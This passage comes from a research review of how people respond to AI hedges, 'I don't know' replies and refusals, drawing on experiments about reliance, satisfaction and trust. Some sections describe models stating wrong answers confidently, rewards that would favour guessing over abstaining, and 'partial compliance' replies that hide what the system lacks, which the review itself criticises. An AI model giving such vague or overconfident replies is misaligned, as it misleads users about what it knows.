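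The fall from 86% to 10% in the trivia task is far larger than the 6 to 14 point difference in the medical experiment. Several differences in design contribute to the gap. Marvin's doubtful openings often contained two hedges, participants lost nothing by looking up the answer, and they never saw an answer that might have seemed plausible. Agreement in the medical experiment also includes people who checked a hedged answer and found that it was right. The trivia task therefore measures how people understand a phrase, while the medical task is a better guide to how much the phrase affects reliance in practice.

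### How often models hedge

If people take plain statements as confident, it matters how often models hedge unprompted, and in 2023 they rarely did. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, at most about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When instructed to express how certain they were, the models expressed confidence more often than doubt, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The paper traces this pattern partly to training on human preferences.

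The next generation of models still made confident errors, but fewer of them. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) instructed three models released in 2024 to state their certainty. Of the answers that GPT-4o marked as certain, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. For the two Llama 3.1 models, the English figures were 36% and 38%. The questions and instructions differed from those used in 2023, so the comparison with earlier models is only approximate.

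Rathi and colleagues also repeated the trivia task with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who answered half of the questions in English. Participants relied on confident English phrases 66% of the time, compared with 89% earlier, and this time they relied more on plain statements than on confident ones. The chance that someone will rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain is the reliance rate multiplied by the error rate. For GPT-4o in English, that is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%. This assumes that people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones, which is reasonable if they don't know the subject.

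In Japanese, the same calculation gives 12%, although GPT-4o hedged much more in that language, with 59% of its expressions conveying doubt. The Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of phrase, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so a hedge is weaker evidence of real doubt, and an ideal observer would discount it. If a model started hedging habitually in English, its hedges might lose force there too.

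Newer models still hedge little, at least in one setting. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle task, and each hedged on under 1% of turns. They asked questions more often. When the puzzle was given as an image, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%.

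### What people learn from a system's record

People who use a system repeatedly can learn whether its hedges match its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three 50-round games, each with 25 new players. This time players saw Marvin's full answer and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who relied on all of them would finish with zero points.

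In the calibrated game, every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong. Players at first relied on 94% of confident answers and 7% of hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and 1%, and they made the right choice in 97% of rounds overall. The researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably improved these results.

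In the overconfident game, five of the first 20 rounds had wrong answers in confident wording. After that, the wording was reliable again. In those first 20 rounds, players relied on 81% of confident answers and on 73% of the confident answers that were wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe this as overreliance. But about two thirds of these confident answers were right, so relying on one earned a third of a point on average. A player who knew nothing about capitals had no better strategy.

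The damage is clearer in the last 30 rounds. Players could have chosen correctly every time by accepting answers that sounded confident and rejecting those that sounded doubtful, but they did so only 86% of the time. Five confident errors had made them less sure what either kind of wording meant. The effect persisted until the game ended, so the experiment cannot show how long it would have lasted.

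Underconfidence did more harm than overconfidence at first, but the harm did not last. When Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds, players made the right choice only 66% of the time in those rounds, compared with 76% in the overconfident game. In the last 30 rounds, they chose correctly 98% of the time. This agrees with the experiments on human witnesses, in which a confident error damaged credibility more than a doubtful one.

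### Hedging the right answers

In the calibrated game, the researchers knew the answers, so they could hedge exactly the right ones. A real system has to decide which answers to hedge. Poelitz and colleagues compared the two situations in their puzzle task. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes each piece to an AI, which picks from 24 similar ones. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them. The person usually can't see which piece the AI has placed and has to rely on its message.

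For the main experiment, 210 people in the United Kingdom read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and took the instructor's side. They rated how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece and how confident it sounded, and they said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right on only about 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- *Generic*: the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction
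- *Described*: the original message plus a precise description of the chosen piece
- *Hedged*: the described version, with words of doubt that the researchers added to some of the moves they knew to be wrong
- *Self-hedged*: the described version, with the same words of doubt wherever the model's own uncertainty was high
- *Visible board*: the original message and a view of the board

| | Generic | Described | Hedged | Self-hedged | Visible board |
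|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chance that the piece is right (0 to 100) | 77.6 | 67.3 | 56.1 | 61.5 | 53.7 |
| How confident the AI sounds (0 to 100) | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.3 |
| Right moves accepted | 79.0% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Wrong moves accepted | 78.3% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% | 30.1% |

With the generic messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. With hedged messages, they rated the moves as less likely to be right (56.1 instead of 77.6), which was closer to the truth, and accepted fewer than half as many wrong moves. They did about as well as people who could see the board.

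The hedges explain only part of the effect, because the hedged version also described the piece. The description alone lowered the rating to 67.3 and the acceptance of wrong moves to 57.1%. Adding hedges lowered acceptance by another 20.7 points, a barely significant difference. Descriptions let people compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for, but did not change how confident the AI sounded.

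For the self-hedged version, the researchers asked the model to give a probability for each piece being the intended one. They measured how widely it spread these probabilities by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of piece $i$. Entropy is zero when the model puts everything on one piece, and $\ln k$ when it divides its belief equally among $k$ pieces. The AI's message received a hedge when $H$ exceeded 1.34, which corresponds to an equal split among about four pieces.

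In the experiment, this signal barely helped identify wrong moves. Of the 42 moves it selected for a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so random hedging would have done almost as well. One reason is that look-alike pieces caused errors without raising the model's uncertainty. In a separate test, adding similar pieces to the board raised the model's error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed its entropy, because the model often shifted its probability to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it across the candidates.

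Acceptance of the 13 right moves with misplaced hedges dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the 29 hedged wrong moves dropped by only about 16 points, so the losses and gains roughly cancelled out. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves (62% instead of 56%), perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly targeted hedges can do more harm than good. Self-hedging was clearly worse than hedging by researchers who knew the answers, but it was not significantly worse than giving the description unhedged.

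Well-placed hedges did not always stop people from accepting wrong answers either. In the hedged version, every hedged move was wrong, yet people still accepted 34% of them. Players in the calibrated game learned to reject almost all hedged answers, but they had dozens of scored rounds to learn what the hedges meant. The puzzle participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences.

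### The system's general standing

A hedge can lower trust in one answer without lowering trust in the system. Kim and colleagues measured trust in the system at the end of their experiment. People's beliefs about its ability, benevolence and integrity did not differ significantly between the groups, at 3.90 out of 5 after plain answers, 3.86 after first-person hedges and 4.00 after impersonal ones. Their desire to use the system did differ significantly, at 3.25 after plain answers, 2.91 after first-person hedges and 3.36 after impersonal ones. One participant found the system too noncommittal to trust.

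Hedging lowers users' trust much more when a system never sounds sure. In one experiment in *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people answered the same 30 geography questions with two AI agents. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 questions. For the other ten, one agent sounded certain and the other doubtful. Participants rated the doubtful agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5 and the confident one's at 3.35. Only 39.8% would have chosen the doubtful agent's help for another round, compared with 74% for the confident agent.

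Participants never saw the agents' actual answers, so they had little besides tone to judge by. They also met both agents in one sitting, which invites comparison, as it did for the students who preferred the bolder of two financial advisers. In the medical experiment, each person saw a single system that hedged half the time and otherwise gave full answers with links. Reluctance to work with the doubtful agent may also have been practical, because the alternative was to answer alone and an assistant that is never sure saves little work.

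People relied on the doubtful agent's moderate phrases about five points more often than on the same phrases from the confident agent, even though they thought less of the doubtful agent. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20 points. That phrase was the doubtful agent's most confident and the confident agent's least confident, so people apparently judged it against each agent's usual tone. Two systems could therefore use the same phrase with the same probability of being right and still get different reactions.

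The medical experiment leaves developers with a trade-off, because the wording that did most to stop people following wrong answers also made them less keen to use the system. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance that draws on Kim and colleagues, presents first-person hedges as a possible way to reduce overreliance. Its examples include "I am 60% confident that", which the experiment did not test. The page warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them on their own users first.

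## How do users judge an AI that gives no answer?

People seem to judge a single no-answer reply differently from a whole system that sometimes gives no answer, which would explain why two experiments seem to conflict. Nahar and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with single no-answer replies than with false answers. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that people thought a system that abstained was less competent or trustworthy than one that always answered.

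### Satisfaction with single replies

Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The questions included whether brown sugar is healthier than white and what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct answer and a believable false one for each question. For each question, a participant saw either one of these answers or a reply that gave no answer. In two of the five groups, the no-answer replies came with a reason.

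The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column averages the other three, weighted by how many of the 18 replies were of each kind.

| System | Correct answers | False answers | No-answer replies | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Abstains twice, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Abstains twice, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
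| Abstains four times, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Abstains four times, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

A reply with no answer and no reason scored about 1.8 points below a false answer, more than twice the gap between false and correct answers.

Participants rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. A typical false answer therefore looked as if it might well be right, so the results don't show that people knowingly preferred falsehoods to no answer. Participants also never chose between the two. They rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", and someone who received no answer could give the lowest score simply because there was no answer to rate. At the end, participants said how far they agreed that they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. The average was 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly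 neutral.

The satisfaction scores still imply that abstaining would lower satisfaction, even if a system abstained only when its answer would have been false. Suppose a system replaced four of its nine false answers with unexplained no-answer replies and kept all nine correct answers. The share of its definite answers that were correct would rise from 50% to 64%. But if people rated each kind of reply as they did in the experiment, average satisfaction would fall from 3.38 to about 2.99. If such scores were used as training rewards, the answer threshold would be below zero, so guessing would earn a higher reward than abstaining however unsure the system was.

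Giving a reason raised satisfaction with no-answer replies from 1.23 to 1.91 when those replies were rare. When they were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. The difference between these two effects was significant, so the benefit of giving a reason does seem to depend on how often the AI gives no answer. Even when no-answer replies were rare and explained, they scored more than a point below false answers.

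It is less clear why reasons stopped working. Participants who received four explained no-answer replies read each of the two reasons twice, word for word, so the reasons may have started to look like stock phrases. Or people may accept a reason for an occasional missing answer but not for regular ones. The experiment varied the number of no-answer replies and the repetition of the wording together, so it can't separate these explanations.

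When no-answer replies came without a reason, satisfaction was the same whether people received two or four. The scores were already so close to the minimum of 1 that they had little room to fall, so this doesn't show that people are indifferent to how many they get.

### Ratings of the whole system

People's dissatisfaction with individual replies mostly did not carry over to their ratings of the system. In the final rating, out of 5, the system that never abstained scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the four that did (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Neither how often a system abstained nor whether it gave a reason made a significant difference.

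If people had averaged their satisfaction with the 18 replies, the abstaining systems would have scored about 0.32 points lower, just outside the confidence interval. The comparison is rough, because a point of satisfaction may not equal a point on the final rating, but it suggests that people gave the no-answer replies less weight than a plain average would.

One likely reason is that even the systems that abstained most gave 14 definite answers, and people found these as satisfying as those from the system that never abstained. People also rated qualities such as friendliness, which a polite admission of ignorance may not affect.

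Another possible explanation is that participants saw only one system. They could compare a no-answer reply with the definite answers they had seen from it a minute earlier, but not with another system's replies. As with hedging, abstention might lower users' opinion of a system more in a side-by-side comparison than it did in this experiment.

### People who want definite answers

The average rating also doesn't show how people differ. Need for cognitive closure is the desire for definite answers and the dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it before the task with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They then estimated how people with a high need (one standard deviation above the average) or a low need (one below) would rate each system. About one person in six scores above the high level, and about as many score below the low level.

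| Need for closure | System that never abstained | Average of the abstaining systems |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 3.30 |
| Average | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| High | 3.64 | 3.23 |

People with a high need for closure rated the system that never abstained significantly higher than the one that did. People with a low need for closure tended to rate the abstaining system higher, but not significantly. These tendencies largely cancel out in the overall average, so a stable average does not mean that abstention left everyone's opinion unchanged.

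People with a high need for closure did not dislike each no-answer reply more than other people did. The gap in satisfaction between definite answers and no-answer replies was about 1.9 points at every level of need. People with a high need for closure may remember the unanswered questions better, or give them more weight when they judge the system as a whole, but the experiment did not test either possibility.

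People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. So users who most favor a system that always answers are somewhat less likely to notice when its answers are wrong. Nahar and colleagues therefore advise against lowering a system's standards to please these users, and suggest fuller explanations or clearer next steps instead. The link is a correlation, and another difference between the groups, such as education, could contribute to it.

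### An aid that abstains on ambiguous items

Papenmeier and colleagues studied a simpler task, in which people read phrases that shoppers had written and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket. They analyzed responses from 108 people in the United Kingdom, who read 30 phrases. Twenty of the phrases were clear, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The researchers knew the right label even for the ambiguous phrases because they knew what each shopper had been describing.

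A simulated software aid suggested labels and was always correct on the clear phrases. On the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong suggestions and a third group none. Participants then rated the aid on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Right suggestions | No suggestions | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous phrases labeled correctly | 76% | 69% | 42% |
| Rated performance of the aid | 6.00 | 5.89 | 5.75 |
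| Rated competence | 5.75 | 5.58 | 5.75 |
| Rated trustworthiness | 5.78 | 5.72 | 5.88 |

None of the differences in ratings was significant. Papenmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that abstaining need not damage a system's credibility.

But people gave equally good ratings to the aid that was wrong on 10 of its 30 suggestions. They could see that it handled the clear phrases well, but they could not check the ambiguous ones. If those errors did not lower the ratings, the ratings may also have been too insensitive to show a real effect of abstaining. The groups were also small. Assuming about 36 people in each, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of abstaining on perceived competence, compared with giving right suggestions, runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.4, so a moderate penalty remains possible.

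The effect on people's decisions is much clearer. Compared with no suggestion, a wrong one lowered accuracy by 27 points, while a right one raised it by 7, though that gain was not significant. If an aid has probability $p$ of being right about an ambiguous phrase, these figures imply that its suggestions help on average only when $7p > 27(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 79%. People would therefore do better if an aid with 70% accuracy on ambiguous phrases abstained, even though it would be about as accurate as they are. This assumes that people would follow an aid of mixed accuracy to the same extent.

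Participants often didn't notice the aid's influence. Of those who received wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not affected their choices. Users who don't notice the harm from wrong suggestions have little reason to credit a system for withholding them.

The circumstances also favored the abstaining aid. The instructions told users that the software would reach no decision on some phrases, and users could see that those phrases were ambiguous. An abstention was therefore weak evidence of incompetence. Questions about sugar and chewing gum seem answerable, so "unable to answer" is harder to excuse. Nahar and colleagues also rotated the no-answer replies across questions, regardless of difficulty.

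### Do users infer a stricter standard?

Users can see abstention as a sign of competence only if they infer that a system that sometimes abstains is more reliable when it does answer.

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment understood that a no-answer reply signaled doubt about that particular question. They estimated the system's confidence at about 30% for these replies, roughly 46 points lower than for its definite answers. But they did not conclude that the system was more careful in general. Perceived accuracy was almost the same in all five groups, ranging from 3.86 to 3.98 for correct answers and from 3.05 to 3.16 for false ones. Participants also attributed almost the same confidence to definite answers whether or not the system ever abstained.

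Given the design of that experiment, participants were right to give the abstaining systems no extra credit. The abstaining aid in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment did deserve some, because every suggestion it made was right, while the aid that gave wrong suggestions was right only two thirds of the time. But users couldn't see this difference, and they rated the abstaining aid no higher. So neither experiment tested a selective system that users could recognize as selective.

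Nahar and colleagues also asked directly what people thought when AI systems "refuse to answer". On average, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that it was a sign of failure (2.99 out of 5) or of integrity (3.03). Answers to both questions varied widely, so these averages probably reflect disagreement more than a shared lack of opinion. The questions didn't specify why the system declined, so some participants may have had policy refusals in mind.

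Users might believe that an AI that abstains has a higher standard for answering if they were told so. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people in the United States made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest retirement savings. Participants first made a choice, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group received advice every time. The other received it six times and saw "No advice available" twice. This second group was told that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable, and that any advice reflected high confidence.

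Even so, people in the second group were no more confident in the advice they received than people who always received advice. On the last two decisions, when both groups received advice, the second group rated its confidence in the advice at 68 out of 100 and the other group at 71, which was not a significant difference. Telling users that a system is selective evidently doesn't guarantee that they will trust its answers more. Here too, though, users had no difference in quality to notice, because the researchers withheld advice at random and all of it was sound.

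### What people do after a no-answer reply

The same experiment recorded whether people followed later advice, which neither of the earlier two did. The effect of abstention depended on how expert people considered themselves. Among the 30% who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of advice on the last two decisions from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which was not significant. The difference between the two effects was significant, and Wolczynski and colleagues had planned to test it before they collected the data.

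Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. Before the AI withheld any advice, these experts accepted it about equally often in both groups when their first choice was wrong. Afterwards, they accepted it in 67% of such cases in the group with abstentions and 41% in the group that always received advice. Self-rated skill, rather than actual accuracy, predicted how people responded to abstention.

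Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, since a confident person has to weigh each piece of advice against their own judgment. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the system sometimes abstained (2.1 out of 5 instead of 2.6). But in the statistical analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance.

The comparison group may explain some of the rest. Where the abstaining system gave no advice, the other system told people to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Confident users may have found this tiresome. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement lowered acceptance, but the comparison group had only 55 self-rated experts, too few to rule it out. The experiment therefore shows that giving no advice can be better than giving advice of little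 use, at least for users who trust their own judgment.

People made worse decisions when the AI withheld useful advice. Over the four decisions in which the abstentions occurred, people ended up with a good option 83% of the time, compared with 91% when they always received advice. A real system that withheld mostly bad advice would harm people's decisions less, and might even improve them.

That assumes people who receive no advice decide as well as they would without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. The AI made several predictions about a case and withheld the uncertain ones, explicitly leaving them to the clinician. This partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians also missed more needed treatments than they did without AI.

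The study attributes these omissions to how clinicians responded to abstentions, not to errors in choosing which predictions to withhold. A clinician who sees some predictions but not others might read a missing one as a weak "no". The abstentions made clinicians who were new to AI do worse, but not those with experience of AI, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Papenmeier and colleagues had no group that worked without an aid, so it is unclear whether the 69% accuracy after abstentions is what people would have achieved alone.

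### Short sessions and real use

The experiments with published abstention rates covered a fairly narrow range: 22% of replies in Nahar and colleagues' "frequent" condition, 25% of decisions in Wolczynski and colleagues' system, and 33% of phrases in Papenmeier and colleagues' aid. These rates are well below that of the version of Llama 3.1 that declined more than half of the answerable questions in one test. A system that abstained that often could lose the stable overall rating seen in these experiments, because its definite answers would no longer outnumber its abstentions.

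Because the replies were fixed, participants also could not rephrase a question, add a missing detail or ask where else to look, as people normally do after a no-answer reply. The questions were not their own, either. Somebody who needs an answer may find a no-answer reply more frustrating than these participants did, but a false answer could also harm them. It is hard to say which difference would matter more, particularly since none of these three experiments told people during the task which answers were right.

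Interviews with users of a working system show both reactions. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for policy and development research that says when it doesn't know. Some users saw this as a safeguard against invented answers, and one called the assistant very useful even when it said "I don't know". Another wanted an answer every time and said that if the assistant kept saying it didn't know, "I'm just going to go and use Google". The interviews can't show how common either view is. But unlike participants in the experiments, this user could switch to another tool, so a system could lose users who want an answer every time and still get good ratings from those who stay.

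## Do the reason for a refusal and its wording matter?

A no-answer reply makes users wonder how much the system knows, while a policy refusal makes them wonder why it won't help. Researchers have tested more ways of wording policy refusals than no-answer replies, and designers often apply the findings to both. Some findings seem to carry over, but the most popular wording for a policy refusal would be a bad way to say that the system doesn't know the answer.

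### What a policy refusal conveys

An honest "I don't know" damages an adviser's reputation because poor advisers have to say it more often than good ones. If a rule forbids an answer, good and poor advisers who follow it will decline equally often, so an ideal observer learns nothing about their competence from the refusal. But an observer who suspects that the rule is an excuse for ignorance will treat the refusal partly as an "I don't know."

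A policy refusal can still change how people think the system views them. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the reasons given for refusing. About 70% of refusals cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% claimed inability. Most of these refusals therefore implied that the user was wrong to ask.

In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots' refusals tended to open with contrition and then pass moral judgement. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in no more than 4%. Even when requests concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues studied only the wording of refusals, so their findings don't show how users react to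 it.

A refusal without a reason is ambiguous. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. A user who is used to such replies may take "I can't answer that" to mean that a rule forbids the answer, even when the system doesn't know it. That misreading would keep the system from seeming less competent, but it could also lead the user to rephrase the question until the system guesses.

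People who want emotional support may take a refusal more personally. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, cite earlier work in which refusals left vulnerable users feeling abandoned or invalidated. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Survey participants rated the psychological effect of refusals in real cases from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, so neither group saw refusals as strongly harmful overall, even though most of the cases came from news reports and online complaints. Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) as better than the short-term ones (3.49).

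These ratings concern harm and help, so they are weak evidence about perceived competence. But one of the study's recommendations could also apply to no-answer replies. Participants wanted systems to explain their limits before they refuse a request. The shopping aid whose ratings held up when it abstained had come with a similar warning.

### Brief denials and diversions

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four ways of denying a request: a brief denial without a reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and one that diverted the user to something else. One study covered requests that a model could not fulfil for technical reasons, and a second covered requests restricted by policy. The study of technical limits makes their work unusually relevant to abstention, although a technical limit, such as a missing tool, is not quite the same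 as a missing fact.

Participants found the brief denial more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, probably because a diversion gives the user something to do next, whereas a factual reason only explains the refusal.

A later experiment suggests that diversion is not always better than a reason. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each put eight prepared questions to chatbots and rate the replies. The questions sounded harmless, but each came with a motive that the participant was asked to imagine. For example, somebody who asked how to make fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. Participants received one of five kinds of reply:

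- *Full answer*: specific, usable information
- *Partial compliance*: a deliberately vague reply on the topic, which never mentions that anything is missing
- *Refusal with a reason*: a refusal that explains why
- *Redirection*: a refusal that offers related information
- *Bare refusal*: "I can't answer that" or similar

The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's regression results.

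| | Full answer | Partial compliance | Refusal with a reason | Redirection | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | 3.96 | 2.30 | 2.59 | 1.70 |
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | 4.11 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | 5.34 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.60 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | 4.41 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 2.72 |
| Frustration | 2.30 | 3.41 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.15 |

Giving a reason and redirecting the user each raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points over a bare refusal. Redirection seemed slightly more helpful, but participants found it less transparent. Partial compliance was about 1.3 points more satisfying than either.

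### Does the user's motive matter?

Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude that a user's motive has a negligible effect on how the user reacts to a reply. The kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the motive explained 0.04%.

But the paper's regression results suggest that the average effect is near zero because two opposite effects largely cancel out. They imply that people who imagined a malicious motive rated a bare refusal at about 4.1 for appropriateness, compared with 3.1 among those who imagined a harmless one. The first group rated full answers lower than the second (5.8 against 6.1). People thus took the motive into account, though they still considered it appropriate to answer a malicious request in full, perhaps because the questions were mild and the researchers had checked that the answers contained nothing harmful.

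The paper also reports that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. This conclusion relies on individual terms in a statistical model, but those terms can't be interpreted separately. The model also includes a term for whether the reply suited the motive, which is fully determined by the motive and whether the system refused. Added together, the terms show the opposite for bare refusals, with satisfaction at about 2.4 for a malicious motive and 1.7 for a harmless one. This makes sense, because someone with a harmless motive, such as camping, has more reason to resent a refusal than someone planning arson. However, participants were only playing these roles, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took them.

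### The trouble with partial compliance

Partial compliance did well partly because people didn't recognize it as a refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues designed it to create an illusion of compliance, and participants rated it at least as transparent as an open refusal with a reason. A developer might defend this for a dangerous request by arguing that the user has no right to the missing details.

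That defence doesn't work for a missing fact. Asked for Kalai's birthday, a system using this strategy would say something like "Birthdays of well-known researchers often appear in their biographies and fall throughout the year." The reply is true, but it hides that the system doesn't know the answer. The user may not realize they should look elsewhere, and anyone judging the system's competence is misled.

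A partial answer to a factual question can be honest if it separates what the system knows from what it doesn't, as in the hedged answer "I think it's in autumn, but I don't know the day." People rated partial compliance highly, but they might like this kind of reply less, because it could lose much of its appeal when the system admits what it doesn't know.

The study also found that the nine models it tested rarely used partial compliance, and that five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, often ranked it as the worst kind of refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues think this conflicts with user preferences and that developers should correct it. But if developers did so by rewarding vagueness in general, models could also learn to be vague about facts they don't know.

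### Asking a question first

A system can sometimes avoid both guessing and abstaining by asking the user for more information. This works when the user has the missing detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such questions affect the way people treat the answer that follows. They had 180 people plan everyday purchases and outings with a chatbot. One task was to buy a smart lock and have it installed within a week. Half of the participants immediately received a plan based on randomly chosen preferences. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and received a plan based on their answers.

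Every participant saw three plans, one sound and two faulty. Each faulty plan broke one requirement shown on the same screen, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks. Participants could accept the plan unchanged or mark parts for the chatbot to revise.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
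| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The questions made plans fit people's wishes better and reduced requests for changes based on preference from 19% to 11%. Few participants found the questions a burden. But people checked the plans less and accepted more of the faulty ones.

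The questions made people more willing to accept any plan, sound or faulty, but no worse at telling the two apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and faulty plans was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. If the benefit of accepting a sound plan equals the harm of accepting a faulty one, these figures imply that the greater willingness helps when more than about 46% of plans are sound. Only a third of the plans in the experiment were sound.

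The extra trust that people placed in a plan seems to have been mostly limited to the parts they had been asked about. Among participants who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty plan when the error was in one of those parts, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Somebody who had just said they wanted to install the lock themselves may have considered the installation settled and overlooked the late delivery. Or that part of the plan may have looked right because it matched their choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Ratings of general trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so a developer who monitored only those ratings would have missed the change in reliance.

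Factual errors may be even harder to notice than broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the sources. If clarifying questions also make people less careful with factual answers, they could miss most factual errors. The main experiment tested only broken requirements, and its clarifying questions were about tastes, so it doesn't show what happens when a system asks for a fact it needs, such as the dog's weight. In that case, the question may improve the answer enough to make up for any drop in checking.

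### One unknown birthday, four replies

Suppose a user asks for Kalai's birthday and the system can't determine it. A clarifying question would help little, because the user has no missing detail to supply. The table shows four other ways to reply and how far the experiments support each.

| Reply | Evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial: "I'm unable to answer that question." | Poor ratings in Nahar and colleagues, who studied missing knowledge, and in both studies of refusal styles | Whether users mistake it for a privacy rule |
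| Reason: "I can't say, because my sources give different dates." | More satisfying than a bare denial when no-answer replies were rare, but not clearly so when they were frequent | Whether reasons written for each question keep working |
| Partial answer: "I think it's in autumn, but I don't know the day." | Indirect: hedges made people rely less on wrong answers | Whether users prefer it to a plain no-answer reply |
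| Pointer: "I don't know, but his university web page may say." | Indirect: Wester and colleagues found that people liked diversions | Whether users follow the pointer and find the fact |

The evidence against bare denials is the strongest, since people disliked them whether the cause was missing knowledge or policy. The evidence for giving reasons is nearly as strong, but users learn different things from a reason in each case. "That would invade his privacy" explains a rule, while "my sources give different dates" shows that the question is hard to settle. An ideal observer should think no less of a system that can't answer a question nobody could answer from the same sources. "I couldn't find enough information" protects the system's reputation less, because a better system might have found more. Nahar and colleagues gave participants both kinds of reason but reported their effect together,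 so it is unclear whether users draw this distinction.

Pointing users to another source may work better when a system lacks a fact than when it must withhold one. A system that lacks someone's birthday can send the user to a page that might contain it, but a system that withholds instructions for a weapon can't direct the user to instructions elsewhere, so it has to offer a safer topic that the user didn't ask about. A pointer to a missing fact could therefore be more useful than the redirections that Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested, provided that the system doesn't invent the source.

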